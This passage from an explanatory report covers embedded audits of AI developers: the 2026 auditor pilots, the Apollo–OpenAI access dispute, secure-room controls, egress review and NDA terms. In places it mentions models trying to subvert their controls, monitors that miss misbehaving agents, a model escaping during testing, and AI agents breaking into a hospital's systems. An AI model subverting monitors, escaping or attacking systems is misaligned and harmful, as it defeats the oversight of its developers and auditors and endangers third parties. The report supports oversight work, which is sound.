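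Regular visits, such as one every three months, remove that choice and let auditors compare results over time. But the developer knows when the auditors are coming and can tidy up documents or coach staff. The schedule may also miss the times when an audit would be most useful, such as just after a new model goes into internal use.

In an event-based audit, the auditor and developer agree in advance which events will trigger a review, such as a large rise in a model's abilities, new tools or permissions for AI agents, changes to monitoring, or a serious incident. Most of these events are visible only inside the company, so the auditor relies on the developer to report them and to judge which ones count. A trigger defined as "any model that scores above a stated threshold on a stated test" leaves less room for argument than "a major increase in capability". Some triggers, such as a serious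 incident, occur only after the harm has happened.

Unannounced visits are the best way to see a company on an ordinary day. International nuclear inspectors use them, as do inspectors of British restaurants and of American food and drug factories. An AI developer might need time to vet visitors, issue laptops and arrange access, so it would know about a visit beforehand. It could do most of this in advance for a standing group of auditors, any of whom could then arrive unannounced during an agreed period. Surprise is less useful when auditors are examining something that is hard to change at short notice. For example, a developer can't retrain a large model overnight the way it could rewrite a policy document.

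### The pledges of September 2026

Both embedded assessments before September 2026 were short and narrow. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a call for AI companies to control the pace of development, with embedded auditors as the first step. He said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host them. According to Charnock and colleagues, the pledge included ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk teams.

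Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, then promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said they generally supported the idea.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had received employee-like access, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Its other evaluators get less access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The table sets out the terms of these arrangements and of the two earlier audits. For OpenAI's pilots, it relies partly on long extracts from the company's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds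 Good Evaluators*.

| Audit | People and time | Models, systems and records | Room to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Part of the live monitoring of AI agents | A follow-up was only a tentative plan |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days on site, after an original plan of two | Transcripts of the Hugging Face incident, with no chance to query the model | OpenAI agreed to additional visits |
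| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six people; Amodei had pledged ongoing access | Employee-like access; Amodei had pledged permissions comparable to those of internal risk teams | Broad access from the start |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months | For the first of two stages: selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records (the extent is in dispute) | May ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance |
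| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI must approve | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; their raw written reasoning; selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents | May request more; OpenAI decides and Transluce publishes the outcome |
| METR at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
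| Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | A team of interpretability researchers | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | Works within an agreed scope, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning, which appears in the terms for METR, is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success.

If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI, compared with three person-weeks for METR's first audit at Anthropic. By that measure, the new pilots are a large step forward. The pilots differ from Anthropic's October arrangement mainly in how they define access. Anthropic started from a type of employee, whereas OpenAI started from a list of projects and decided what access each one needed.

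### Whether OpenAI's pilots meet Altman's pledge

Before its pilot began, Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it welcomed access to information that outsiders had not generally had, but that this was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the non-profit AI safety group Nightingale, was more critical, telling NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI controls these conversations tightly. Under Apollo's own rules, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee worried about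 management might reasonably decide not to contact Apollo.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. In these statements, OpenAI did not claim that assessors have the same access as employees.

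The pilots clearly fall short of the standard of parity that Charnock and colleagues describe, but there is disagreement about where they are heading. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible auditors and given them valuable work. However, OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company might be retreating from that promise. There is some evidence that it is not, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the first six weeks with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details.

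### The dispute over Apollo's assessment

Apollo's pilot was the most ambitious of the four. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) said the team would assess models throughout training, testing and internal use, "with scoped rules of access". The pilot's four areas of work matched the four claims about subversion that Apollo had set out in October. OpenAI listed the same claims and divided the work into two stages. For the first, it promised a range of models, checkpoints, data and monitoring records, researchers who could explain them, and computing power for independent tests.

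According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said early on that the terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. It went ahead with an assurance that it could publicly explain the limits of its work.

The disagreement was public by 4 December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment to be "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decision while the two sides were still talking. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* by Faisal (2026) reports both statements and quotes a memo in which Nightingale said that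 the access on offer was less than OpenAI had announced in November, and too little to assess the claims in Apollo's remit. The talks were still going on as of 5 December.

Meinke was describing the full scope of the assessment and Chen the initial access, so both statements could be accurate if OpenAI meant to begin with one part of one model's training and consider more later. Even then, Apollo would have been in a difficult position, because it would have committed six people for four months without knowing whether it would get further access. As quoted by Faisal, Chen did not specify what initial access OpenAI had in mind, so the statement does not show that Meinke was wrong about the amount.

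If Meinke's description is right, Nightingale's conclusion follows fairly directly from the claims themselves. Apollo could look for tasks that rewarded subversion in the part of training it saw. Finding one would be important, but finding none would not rule out such tasks in the rest of training or in other models. If Apollo could also query the model, it could test how that model behaves. It could also check whether monitors notice suspicious reasoning in the training records. But one model's training records could not establish that no model had attempted subversion during internal use, because that claim is about what models did after staff began using them.

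A narrow scope can be enough when the question is equally narrow. METR's first assessment under the November agreements covers only one training run, but the question is also about that run. OpenAI names the run, lists the kinds of records METR can sample and lets METR set its own priorities within those limits. Apollo's claims, however, cover training, testing and internal use in general, while OpenAI describes the access as covering "selected" models and "relevant" data. OpenAI does not say who selects the models or decides which data is relevant.

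A schedule in the agreement would have settled the matter by linking each claim to particular models, stages of training and records, and setting a date by which the developer must provide them. For Apollo's first claim, it might require access by the tenth day to every reinforcement learning stage of two named models, with checkpoints from each stage and a random sample of the training tasks. For the third claim, it might require logs of all internal use of the same models over three months. The second stage of the assessment would have its own entries and dates. Meinke and Chen could then have compared what OpenAI had provided with what it had promised. Neither of them mentioned such a schedule, though one may exist.

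The schedule would also need a rule for changes. OpenAI might have good reasons to withdraw an item, such as a security problem or the cancellation of a model, but it should have to state the reason and offer a substitute. If no substitute would do, Apollo should be free to drop the affected claim and report that it had not tested that claim. Otherwise OpenAI could narrow the evidence while keeping the ambitious claims in the announcement.

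Developers may object that they can't name unreleased models in a contract, or that they don't know in advance what an auditor will need. A confidential annex would solve the first problem. A right to request more access would help with the second, since a fixed schedule alone could hold the auditor to a scope that turns out to be wrong. Before Apollo signed, a schedule would have shown it how much of the work it could do, while it could still ask for more access, reduce its claims or decline the job. It would not have made OpenAI any more willing to share its training records.

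## Setting up the secure facility

A developer is more likely to open its training records to auditors if it can control what leaves the building. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) treat on-site work under strict protocols as one layer of protection, alongside technical measures such as enclaves and legal ones such as NDAs. They call on-site work "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". About a year later, METR carried out its first audit inside Anthropic.

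Courts, bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors were using most of these controls long before AI audits existed, to examine things that owners wanted to keep secret. Each control guards against a particular loss, and nearly all make the audit slower or narrower.

### Vetting, entry and personal devices

Before auditors arrive, the developer checks who they are, where they have worked and whether they might misuse what they learn. This vetting is the main protection against an auditor who intends to steal. It also gives the developer a veto over the audit team. Companies rarely have to explain why they rejected someone on security grounds, so a developer could turn away the researcher most likely to find a fault.

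The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, faces the same problem. Charnock and colleagues point out that a state must consent to each inspector, partly to protect its industrial secrets. The IAEA's 1972 model agreement partly remedies this. If a state objects to an inspector, the agency proposes another, and if repeated refusals would impede inspections, the agency's head can refer the matter to its governing board. An AI auditor could ask for a similar procedure, or at least for the right to publish how many of its people the developer rejected.

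Auditors then need somewhere to work. When the European Central Bank (ECB) inspects a bank, the bank must provide secured offices, with individual workstations in a lockable room. The lock keeps out people with no part in the inspection, and a record of who entered helps to trace a leak. The lock can also protect the inspectors' papers from the bank's staff if the inspectors control the key. However, auditors can work only where the room is and when it is open. This restriction matters little over four months but could seriously hamper a six-day investigation.

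Auditors may have to hand over their phones, laptops and smartwatches at the door. This rule comes from US facilities for sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that requires special approval even for people with a security clearance. A phone can photograph a screen, record a conversation or store a stolen file. But without one, auditors can't quickly ask an absent colleague for advice or look up a method in their own files. A computer with ordinary internet access in a neighbouring room would solve much of this problem, as long as nobody could move files to it from the secure room.

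### Computers, accounts and logs

Inside the room, auditors use computers that the developer owns and manages. The developer can block the ports for portable drives, restrict network connections and wipe the machines at the end. US federal security standards similarly restrict the use of personally owned devices to handle an organisation's information.

Patent cases provide a strict version of this arrangement. A company that accuses a rival of using its invention may need to read the rival's source code to prove it. The federal court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model protective order for such cases. Under that order, the accuser's lawyers and experts read the code on a secured computer without internet access, usually at the office of the rival's lawyers. They may not copy the code to any device. They can request paper copies of limited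 portions reasonably needed for court documents, and the rival can challenge the amount. A log records each inspection.

An AI auditor's computer needs a connection to the developer's internal systems and to approved AI tools, but should preferably have no connection to the outside world. A computer with no network connection is adequate for reading code, but AI auditors also have to run models, often on many processors, and may need help from other AI systems, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI.

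Keeping access on the developer's machines also makes the auditor's own security less critical. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later systematically probed its public-facing infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident, but a stolen key to a white-box interface would have been far more serious.

Each auditor also needs an account that, under the principle of least privilege, gives access only to what the task requires. This limits the damage if someone misuses the account or takes it over, and makes auditors less likely to come across unrelated secrets. ECB inspectors, for example, receive read-only access to the relevant systems, so they can't accidentally change a bank's records.

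An auditor who has to plant a false alert or attack a monitor to see whether it works needs more than read-only access. Narrow accounts also prevent auditors from seeing records they do not yet know to ask for. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving auditors the same permissions as the developer's own risk staff, which would keep auditors' access limited without making it too narrow.

The developer can log which files auditors open and which commands they run. Unusual activity, such as opening thousands of files unrelated to the audit, can then trigger an alarm in time to close the account. After a leak, the log may identify the culprit or clear an auditor who never opened the leaked document. But the log also gives the developer a fairly complete record of the auditor's investigation.

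### Escorts and separation from other work

An escort keeps visitors from entering rooms or reading screens they are not authorised to see. US nuclear plants must escort visitors in protected areas. In facilities for sensitive compartmented information, cleared staff must stay with uncleared people at all times. The second rule suggests a sensible limit for AI audits, since it requires escorts only for people who have not been vetted. A constant escort may be reasonable for a specialist who comes for an afternoon, but escorting a vetted team for months would tie up staff and force the team to schedule even short questions.

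The IAEA's 1972 model agreement also allows a state to send escorts with inspectors, as long as the escorts do not delay or impede the inspectors' work. An AI developer could accept the same condition and set a specific time limit, for example by promising that an escort will be available within 15 minutes during working hours.

Putting auditors on a separate floor, away from teams whose work has nothing to do with the audit, can partly replace an escort, because the auditors are less likely to overhear product plans or see an unreleased design. Companies planning a merger use a stricter form of separation. They need each other's prices and costs to judge whether the deal makes sense, but competition law limits what rivals may share before it closes, and neither company wants the other to have learned its secrets if the deal collapses. They put the data in a **clean room**, a separate physical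 or digital space that logs access and doesn't allow anyone to remove material. A small team, often of outside consultants, analyses the data and passes on only general results. For example, it might report that joint purchasing would save $40 million a year without revealing what either company pays its suppliers.

A clean room works because both companies know roughly what they want to calculate, which an AI auditor often does not. Nuclear inspections show how much inspectors can miss when they see only agreed parts of a site. In routine inspections under the 1972 model, IAEA inspectors go to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities, where they can follow the flow of nuclear material without seeing the whole plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA regularly checked its declared material. Some of the secret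 work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors were already visiting. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

A similar gap can arise even when an AI developer is not hiding anything. OpenAI's monitors for models' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. An auditor who could examine only the monitors might have found that they worked well without learning that some of the riskiest activity took place where they did not run. Separation is therefore safest when auditors can see a complete list of systems, including those outside the audit's scope, and can ask to visit one of them.

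### Notes, egress review and the last day

Auditors need notes to write an accurate report and to defend it if the developer disputes what they saw. But notes can also contain confidential details, such as lines of code or the proportions of a data recipe. A developer might therefore issue notebooks that stay in the room or have its lawyers read every page before an auditor takes it away.

Auditors also record their suspicions in their notes. A lawyer who reads "ask the night shift why these alerts were closed" learns where the audit is heading and could warn the night shift. Charnock and colleagues mention escrow, in which a third party holds the notes, as an alternative to review by lawyers. If that third party also checked the notes for secrets, the developer would not have to read them, and neither side could alter them after a dispute began.

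Everything else that leaves, including charts, tables and code, goes through **egress review**. The closest model is the secure research environment for health data. Researchers analyse patients' records inside the environment but can't download them. To take out a result, they submit it to a checker, who looks for anything that could identify a patient. Suppose a table shows that one person in a small village has a rare disease. The neighbours might easily work out who it is, so the checker could ask the researchers to combine several villages or hide the number.

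At an AI developer, the auditor might want to export a chart of how often a model tried to subvert its controls at each checkpoint. The horizontal axis gives the number of training steps, which the developer considers a trade secret. The reviewer could ask the auditor to label the checkpoints A to F instead. The chart would still show whether the attempts became more frequent during training, which is what the auditor needs to report.

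Someone who checks health data protects patients and usually has no stake in whether the study finds that a drug works. An AI developer's reviewer, however, works for the company under audit and may be too quick to call an embarrassing chart secret. The two sides can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on a list of protected information and a deadline for decisions. The reviewer should have to say which item on the list a file would reveal, and somebody outside the reviewer's team should hear objections. Auditors may also need to send their colleagues material that they will never publish, so a file should not have to be fit for the public report to pass egress review.

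On the last day of the audit, the developer closes the accounts, cancels the badges and takes back its computers. Otherwise an attacker might later find a forgotten account. The developer also needs to be able to cut off access at once if it detects a theft, but it could use this power to stop an audit it finds inconvenient. Outside an emergency, it should have to give notice and a reason before cutting off access.

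If all access ends on the last day of on-site work, the auditor cannot check a number that a reader of the draft report later questions. METR and Redwood Research might have had this problem if OpenAI had not allowed further visits. One solution is for the developer to keep a sealed copy of the evidence for an agreed period and let auditors return to consult it.

### How well the room protects different secrets

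A simple calculation shows how much egress review can achieve. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte. Suppose auditors can export 1 megabyte (10⁶ bytes) a day after review. Copying the model through that channel would take

10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶ days,

or about 2,700 years. Compressing each parameter to half a byte, which usually costs some accuracy, would reduce the time to about 1,400 years.

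This assumes that data can leave only through reviewed exports. If an auditor can connect a portable drive to a computer with access to the weights, the export limit offers little protection, because a drive that writes 1 gigabyte a second could copy the same terabyte in about 17 minutes. With exports limited to 1 gigabyte a day, the copy would take 1,000 days. If ten auditors each had that allowance, they could finish in 100 days, which is less than the four months that Apollo planned to spend at OpenAI. The developer should therefore set the limit for the whole team and keep a running total of its exports.

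A limit of 1 megabyte a day is generous for written findings. It allows about 170,000 words, which would take a reviewer more than 11 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so the reviewer would run out of time before the auditors reached the limit. The same limit is very tight for raw data from inside a model. In a model with 60 layers and 10,000 activations per layer for each token, at two bytes each, the activations for a single token take up 1.2 megabytes. Auditors would therefore have to do nearly all their white-box analysis in the room and export only the results.

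Know-how is much smaller. A valuable training method can fit in a kilobyte, or about 170 words, which is enough to say which kinds of data to combine, in what proportions, and when to change the mixture. A kilobyte is a thousandth of the daily allowance, and a determined thief could hide it in the last digits of a harmless-looking table. Even an honest auditor may leave the facility remembering the method.

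A secure room protects model weights well but does little to protect know-how. Adding guards or slowing down egress review would barely change this and would make the audit worse. To protect know-how, the developer has to rely on the NDA and cooling-off periods.

The auditor's employer can also reduce the risk of accidental leaks by limiting how many people learn a secret. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

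Tlaie and Farrell recommend matching safeguards to the abilities and intentions of likely attackers. By that standard, an auditor who reads policy documents should not need as secure a room as one who can run the company's best model with its safeguards removed. Treating both as if they might steal the model's weights would waste money and make it harder to recruit good auditors.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic provide

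Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it shows internal information to auditors instead of publishing it because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

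OpenAI includes "a secure, on-site environment" among its protocols for embedded assessments. According to Transluce, OpenAI supplies devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace, and pays for the computing power. Before the pilot, OpenAI reviews each member of the Transluce team and can screen for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests on the models that OpenAI makes available.

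OpenAI's accounts for auditors follow the logic of least privilege. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company says that assessors receive some of the internal resources its researchers use, "based on what each evaluation needs". These can include source code, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. This list covers most of what an auditor could want, but it reveals little about any one team's access, as Apollo's dispute with OpenAI showed.

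Neither Transluce's announcement nor the EconoTimes report mentions escorts, phones, activity logs or the checking of notes. Even with identical accounts, a team that could talk to engineers over lunch and take its notes home would have a very different audit from one that worked in a locked room under supervision. Transluce plans to document its working conditions in its final report using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers may learn more about how OpenAI's arrangements worked in practice.

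### How the controls can weaken an audit

In many of the older regimes, visitors have some power to offset the host's controls. A judge can settle a dispute over source code, and ECB inspectors have legal powers. An auditor invited voluntarily by an AI company may face the same locked rooms and restricted computers without comparable backing, so the details of the controls matter more than they would in a bank inspection.

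The most serious problem is that the developer can watch the auditors. Suppose an auditor suspects that a monitor misses misbehaving AI agents at weekends. On Monday the auditor searches the weekend logs and opens the monitor's settings. The developer's security team can see both actions. By Tuesday an engineer has heard about the search, found the faulty setting and corrected it. The engineer may have acted in good faith, and the company is now safer, but when the auditor tests the monitor on Wednesday, it works. The audit report would then omit both the fault and the fact that nobody had noticed it before the audit.

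Surveillance could also affect what auditors examine. They might hesitate to search for a senior manager's name if that manager could learn of the search, particularly if the auditors hoped for another contract. These concerns are based more on the two sides' incentives than on documented cases, but a developer could address most of them while still keeping its logs.

The model order for patent cases lets the owner of the code watch the reviewers, but only to make sure that they do not record, copy or transmit the code without permission. An AI developer could likewise limit its use of the logs to security. A small security team would hold them and could not share them with the teams under audit unless it suspected a breach. If automatic alarms flagged large transfers and attempts to open forbidden files, nobody would need to read the auditor's ordinary searches. A second log, which the auditor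 could inspect, could record who had looked at the first.

Auditors can protect themselves too. If they request the monitoring records for a whole quarter, the developer can't tell that they care about the weekends. They can also ask for a dated copy of the relevant settings before the audit starts, along with a hash of each file. The developer could still fix a fault during the visit, as it should, but the auditor could show that the fault was there on the first day.

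Restrictions on software can also weaken an audit. A developer has good reason to keep unfamiliar programs off its internal network, because they might contain malicious code or send data out. But auditors who can use only the developer's tools may miss whatever those tools leave out. If the company's search tool omits conversations that staff have deleted, for example, the auditors will not see them and may not realise that anything is missing.

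Nuclear inspectors can arrange to use their own equipment for independent measurements. For AI audits, the developer could review the source code of the auditor's tools before the visit and install them on its own machines. Both sides could then compare hashes to confirm that nobody had changed the code since the review. This takes time, so auditors need to submit their tools early, and they need a quick procedure for small scripts they write during the audit. Confidential test questions are safer in an enclave than on the developer's computers. Allowing Transluce to use "some" of its own tools is a good start, but how much this helps will depend on which ones OpenAI accepts.

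Controls on movement and contact can also make staff less candid. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. An engineer who knows that a monitor is unreliable may not say so in front of an escort who works for the same manager. Even a friendly escort can have this effect, because the engineer does not know what the escort will repeat.

The simplest remedy is for the escort to wait outside during interviews. If the developer insists on supervision elsewhere in the building, the escort should come from a team the auditor isn't examining. Auditors can also interview several people who do the same job, including some chosen at random, so that a manager can't easily tell who made a critical remark. If the developer is worried about staff disclosing secrets, it can brief them beforehand on the few subjects they must avoid.

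Some disagreements over these conditions will need a decision from someone more senior than the security staff. Transluce can take a complaint about its working conditions from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee if the other steps are insufficient. In a six-week pilot, taking a week at each of these three levels would use up half the visit, so auditors should try to settle the rules on escorts, tools and logs before the visit starts.

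## Writing the non-disclosure agreement

After auditors leave the site, the NDA they signed is the main thing that stops them from repeating what they learned. If an auditor breaks it, the developer can sue. The developer must show that the contract covered the information and that the auditor disclosed it, but not that the information was a trade secret. To win more than token damages, it must also prove a loss.

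The NDA also protects the developer's rights against everyone else, so even a developer that trusts its auditors completely has good reason to ask for one. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information counts as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner who reveals a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right in it. A developer that showed auditors its data recipe without an NDA might therefore find it harder to sue a rival who later stole it.

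Neither purpose requires the developer to keep the audit's findings secret. For example, a finding that staff ignore alerts at weekends is embarrassing, but the developer would struggle to argue that its competitive position depends on hiding it. However, an NDA can cover almost anything, so a developer can use one to suppress findings that trade-secret law would not protect.

### The main clauses

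The table gives two versions of each main clause, one that permits a credible audit and one that defeats it.

| Clause | Permits a credible audit | Defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| What is confidential | Listed categories, such as weights, training methods and unpatched vulnerabilities, but not the auditor's own findings | Everything the auditor learns, including its findings and the fact that an audit took place |
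| Exclusions | Information that is public, or that the auditor already had, worked out independently or lawfully received from someone else | None, or only those the auditor can prove with papers it has had to hand back |
| Permitted use | Testing the agreed claims, reporting on them and improving the auditor's own methods | Only uses that the developer approves one by one |
| Who may know | The team on site, named reviewers at the auditing body and its lawyers | Only the people on site |
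| Duration | A separate term for each category, with trade secrets protected for as long as they stay secret | For ever, for everything |
| Remembered know-how | Auditors may use general skills and experience, but not the listed secrets | Auditors may not use anything they remember |
| Notes | The auditor returns the developer's files and keeps its own working papers, sealed, for a fixed period | The auditor destroys everything on the last day |
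| Remedies | A quick hearing before a neutral person, and court orders limited to the secret in question | A fixed penalty for each breach, and a right to block the whole report |
| Liability | A cap that the auditor can insure, except for deliberate theft | No cap, with each member of staff personally liable |

The definition of confidential information matters most, because every other clause depends on it. Commercial NDAs often protect only documents marked "confidential", which works badly for an embedded auditor who learns much of the important information in conversation. The contract could instead protect anything a reasonable person would recognise as part of a listed category, and give the developer a few days to confirm doubtful cases.

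Defining confidential information too broadly can leave a developer with a clause it can't enforce. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they effectively barred a former employee from working in the same field. An auditor is not an employee, but a developer that claims everything as secret takes a similar risk.

The list of people who may know the secrets has to include some who never visit the developer. Colleagues who review an embedded team's work from outside need to see its evidence, and the auditor's lawyers need enough information to advise on what the auditor may publish. The contract should also name the AI tools that auditors may use and say where they run, because an auditor who pastes notes from an audit of OpenAI into Claude sends them to Anthropic.

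A single expiry date is convenient but risky for the developer. In *Structured Capital Solutions v. Commerzbank* (2016), a federal court in New York held that information shared under an NDA lost its trade-secret protection when the NDA expired. A training method may need protection for as long as it stays secret, whereas the threshold of a safety filter may be worthless after the next update. For a vulnerability, the duty of confidentiality could end a set time after the developer fixes it. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days before they publish a flaw, whether or not the company has fixed it.

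The clause on remembered know-how is the hardest to write. Some technology companies agree to a "residuals" clause, which lets the recipient use whatever stays in a person's unaided memory. This would be generous to auditors, but it would give away the secrets they remember, which a guarded room can't protect. Banning any use of what they remember would make it risky for an auditor to examine a second developer. The version in the table uses a distinction that US courts already draw between a person's general skill and an employer's particular secrets. Some cases will still be unclear. An auditor who has seen one company's monitor fail will look for the same fault at the next company, and should be free to do so, but telling the second company where the idea came from would be a breach.

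Destroying notes can be unlawful if a lawsuit is under way or likely, because the parties then have to preserve evidence. The contract should suspend any duty to destroy them in that case.

### Protection for authorised testing

Auditors also need protection for what they do on the developer's systems. Suppose an auditor attacks a monitor, as agreed, and the attack accidentally interrupts a training run. The developer could sue for the lost computing time, or claim that the auditor exceeded its permission and violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

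Charnock and colleagues suggest a **safe harbour**, a promise by the developer not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. The US cybersecurity agency recommends a similar promise to organisations that invite outsiders to report security flaws. Charnock and colleagues want the contract to specify which activities the promise covers and when it lapses. If protection depends on following agreed methods, auditors also have a reason to follow them. A safe harbour for publishing matters just as much, because an auditor who fears a lawsuit may test less or soften its conclusions.

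The promise binds only the developer, not prosecutors or other companies. If a model escaped during testing and damaged someone's website, the website's owner could still sue the auditor. A developer that wants auditors to run dangerous tests could agree to cover such claims if the auditor had followed the agreed precautions.

### Reports to authorities and warnings of danger

Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer has switched off a monitor that its published safety policy describes as running. The auditor may want to tell a regulator, a potential victim or the public. US law protects some of these disclosures even if the NDA forbids them, but it was written mostly for employees.

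The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives an individual immunity under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. The act requires employers to mention this immunity in confidentiality contracts with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can't claim extra damages or legal fees from a person who did not receive the notice.

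An auditor could use this immunity to report the disabled monitor to California's attorney general if the developer appeared to have broken the law. It would not protect a conversation with a journalist or, apparently, with a foreign body such as UK AISI, and it would not cover a practice that was dangerous but legal. The act protects "an individual" from liability under trade-secret law, so it is unclear whether it protects the auditing organisation or covers claims for breach of contract. An NDA can remove both doubts by extending the same protection to the organisation and to claims under the contract.

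Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce an NDA. The rule could matter here if the developer had told investors that the monitor was running. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 over a form used in internal investigations. The form warned witnesses that they could lose their jobs if they discussed their interviews without the legal department's approval. The wording was enough for a fine even though the SEC knew of nobody the form had kept from coming forward.

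California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI safety more directly. It protects a frontier developer's employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A contract cannot take away that right. But an outside auditor's staff, who are best placed to notice a problem, are probably not protected, because they are not the developer's employees. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive also covers people who work for contractors.

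None of these US rules gives auditors a general right to warn people in danger. If an auditor saw a developer's AI agents breaking into a hospital's computers, the hospital would need to know first, but it is neither a regulator nor a lawyer. The American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer reveal a client's confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. An NDA for auditors could borrow that standard and add serious damage to computer systems, where harm from AI agents may begin. The auditor would reveal only what those at risk needed to protect themselves.

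Developers will probably ask for notice before any report so that they can check it for secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that strict notice and review procedures can delay disclosure or discourage auditors from raising concerns. A sensible compromise is to vary the notice requirement by case. An auditor who warns a hospital of an attack can inform the developer at the same time, which may also help to stop the attack. An auditor who reports suspected lawbreaking to an authority should not have to give notice, because the developer could use it to prepare its defence or put pressure on witnesses.

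### Court orders

An NDA is a promise between two parties and cannot stop a court from ordering either of them to hand over documents. A dispute over a data breach at Capital One, an American bank, shows that a company may have little control over a sensitive report once someone sues.

In 2019 a hacker obtained Capital One's data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security company, for help with such incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside law firm signed another agreement with Mandiant, which was to investigate and report to the lawyers. When customers sued, Capital One argued that the report was protected from disclosure because Mandiant had prepared it for litigation.

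In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to the customers' lawyers, and a district judge upheld the order a month later. Mandiant had already agreed to do much the same work, and the bank had not shown that the report would have been different without a lawsuit. Capital One had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. A promise of confidentiality alone would not have protected the report either, since even a law firm's involvement did not.

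An independent AI audit's report would be even harder to withhold on these grounds, because its purpose is to inform outsiders about safety. A developer could try to strengthen its position by having its lawyers commission the audit and receive the results. But the auditor would then be working for the developer's defence, and readers would have good reason to doubt the auditor's independence.

Charnock and colleagues note that developers may hesitate to share board minutes and incident reports because courts might later order their disclosure. This concern is partly justified. A court can already demand ordinary business records from the developer, so showing them to an auditor adds little risk. Sharing legal advice is riskier, because showing it to an outsider can end its legal protection. An audit also creates new documents, such as interview notes, which an opponent in a lawsuit can demand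 from the auditor. Developers can reduce the risk by showing auditors the facts behind a decision but not the legal advice about it.

If a court orders an auditor to disclose confidential material, Charnock and colleagues recommend that the auditor notify the developer, where the law allows, and ask the court to restrict who can see it, for example to lawyers and experts. The developer should pay for this request, since it protects the developer's secrets and a small auditor might otherwise hand everything over to save money. The NDA must also state that obeying the order is not a breach.

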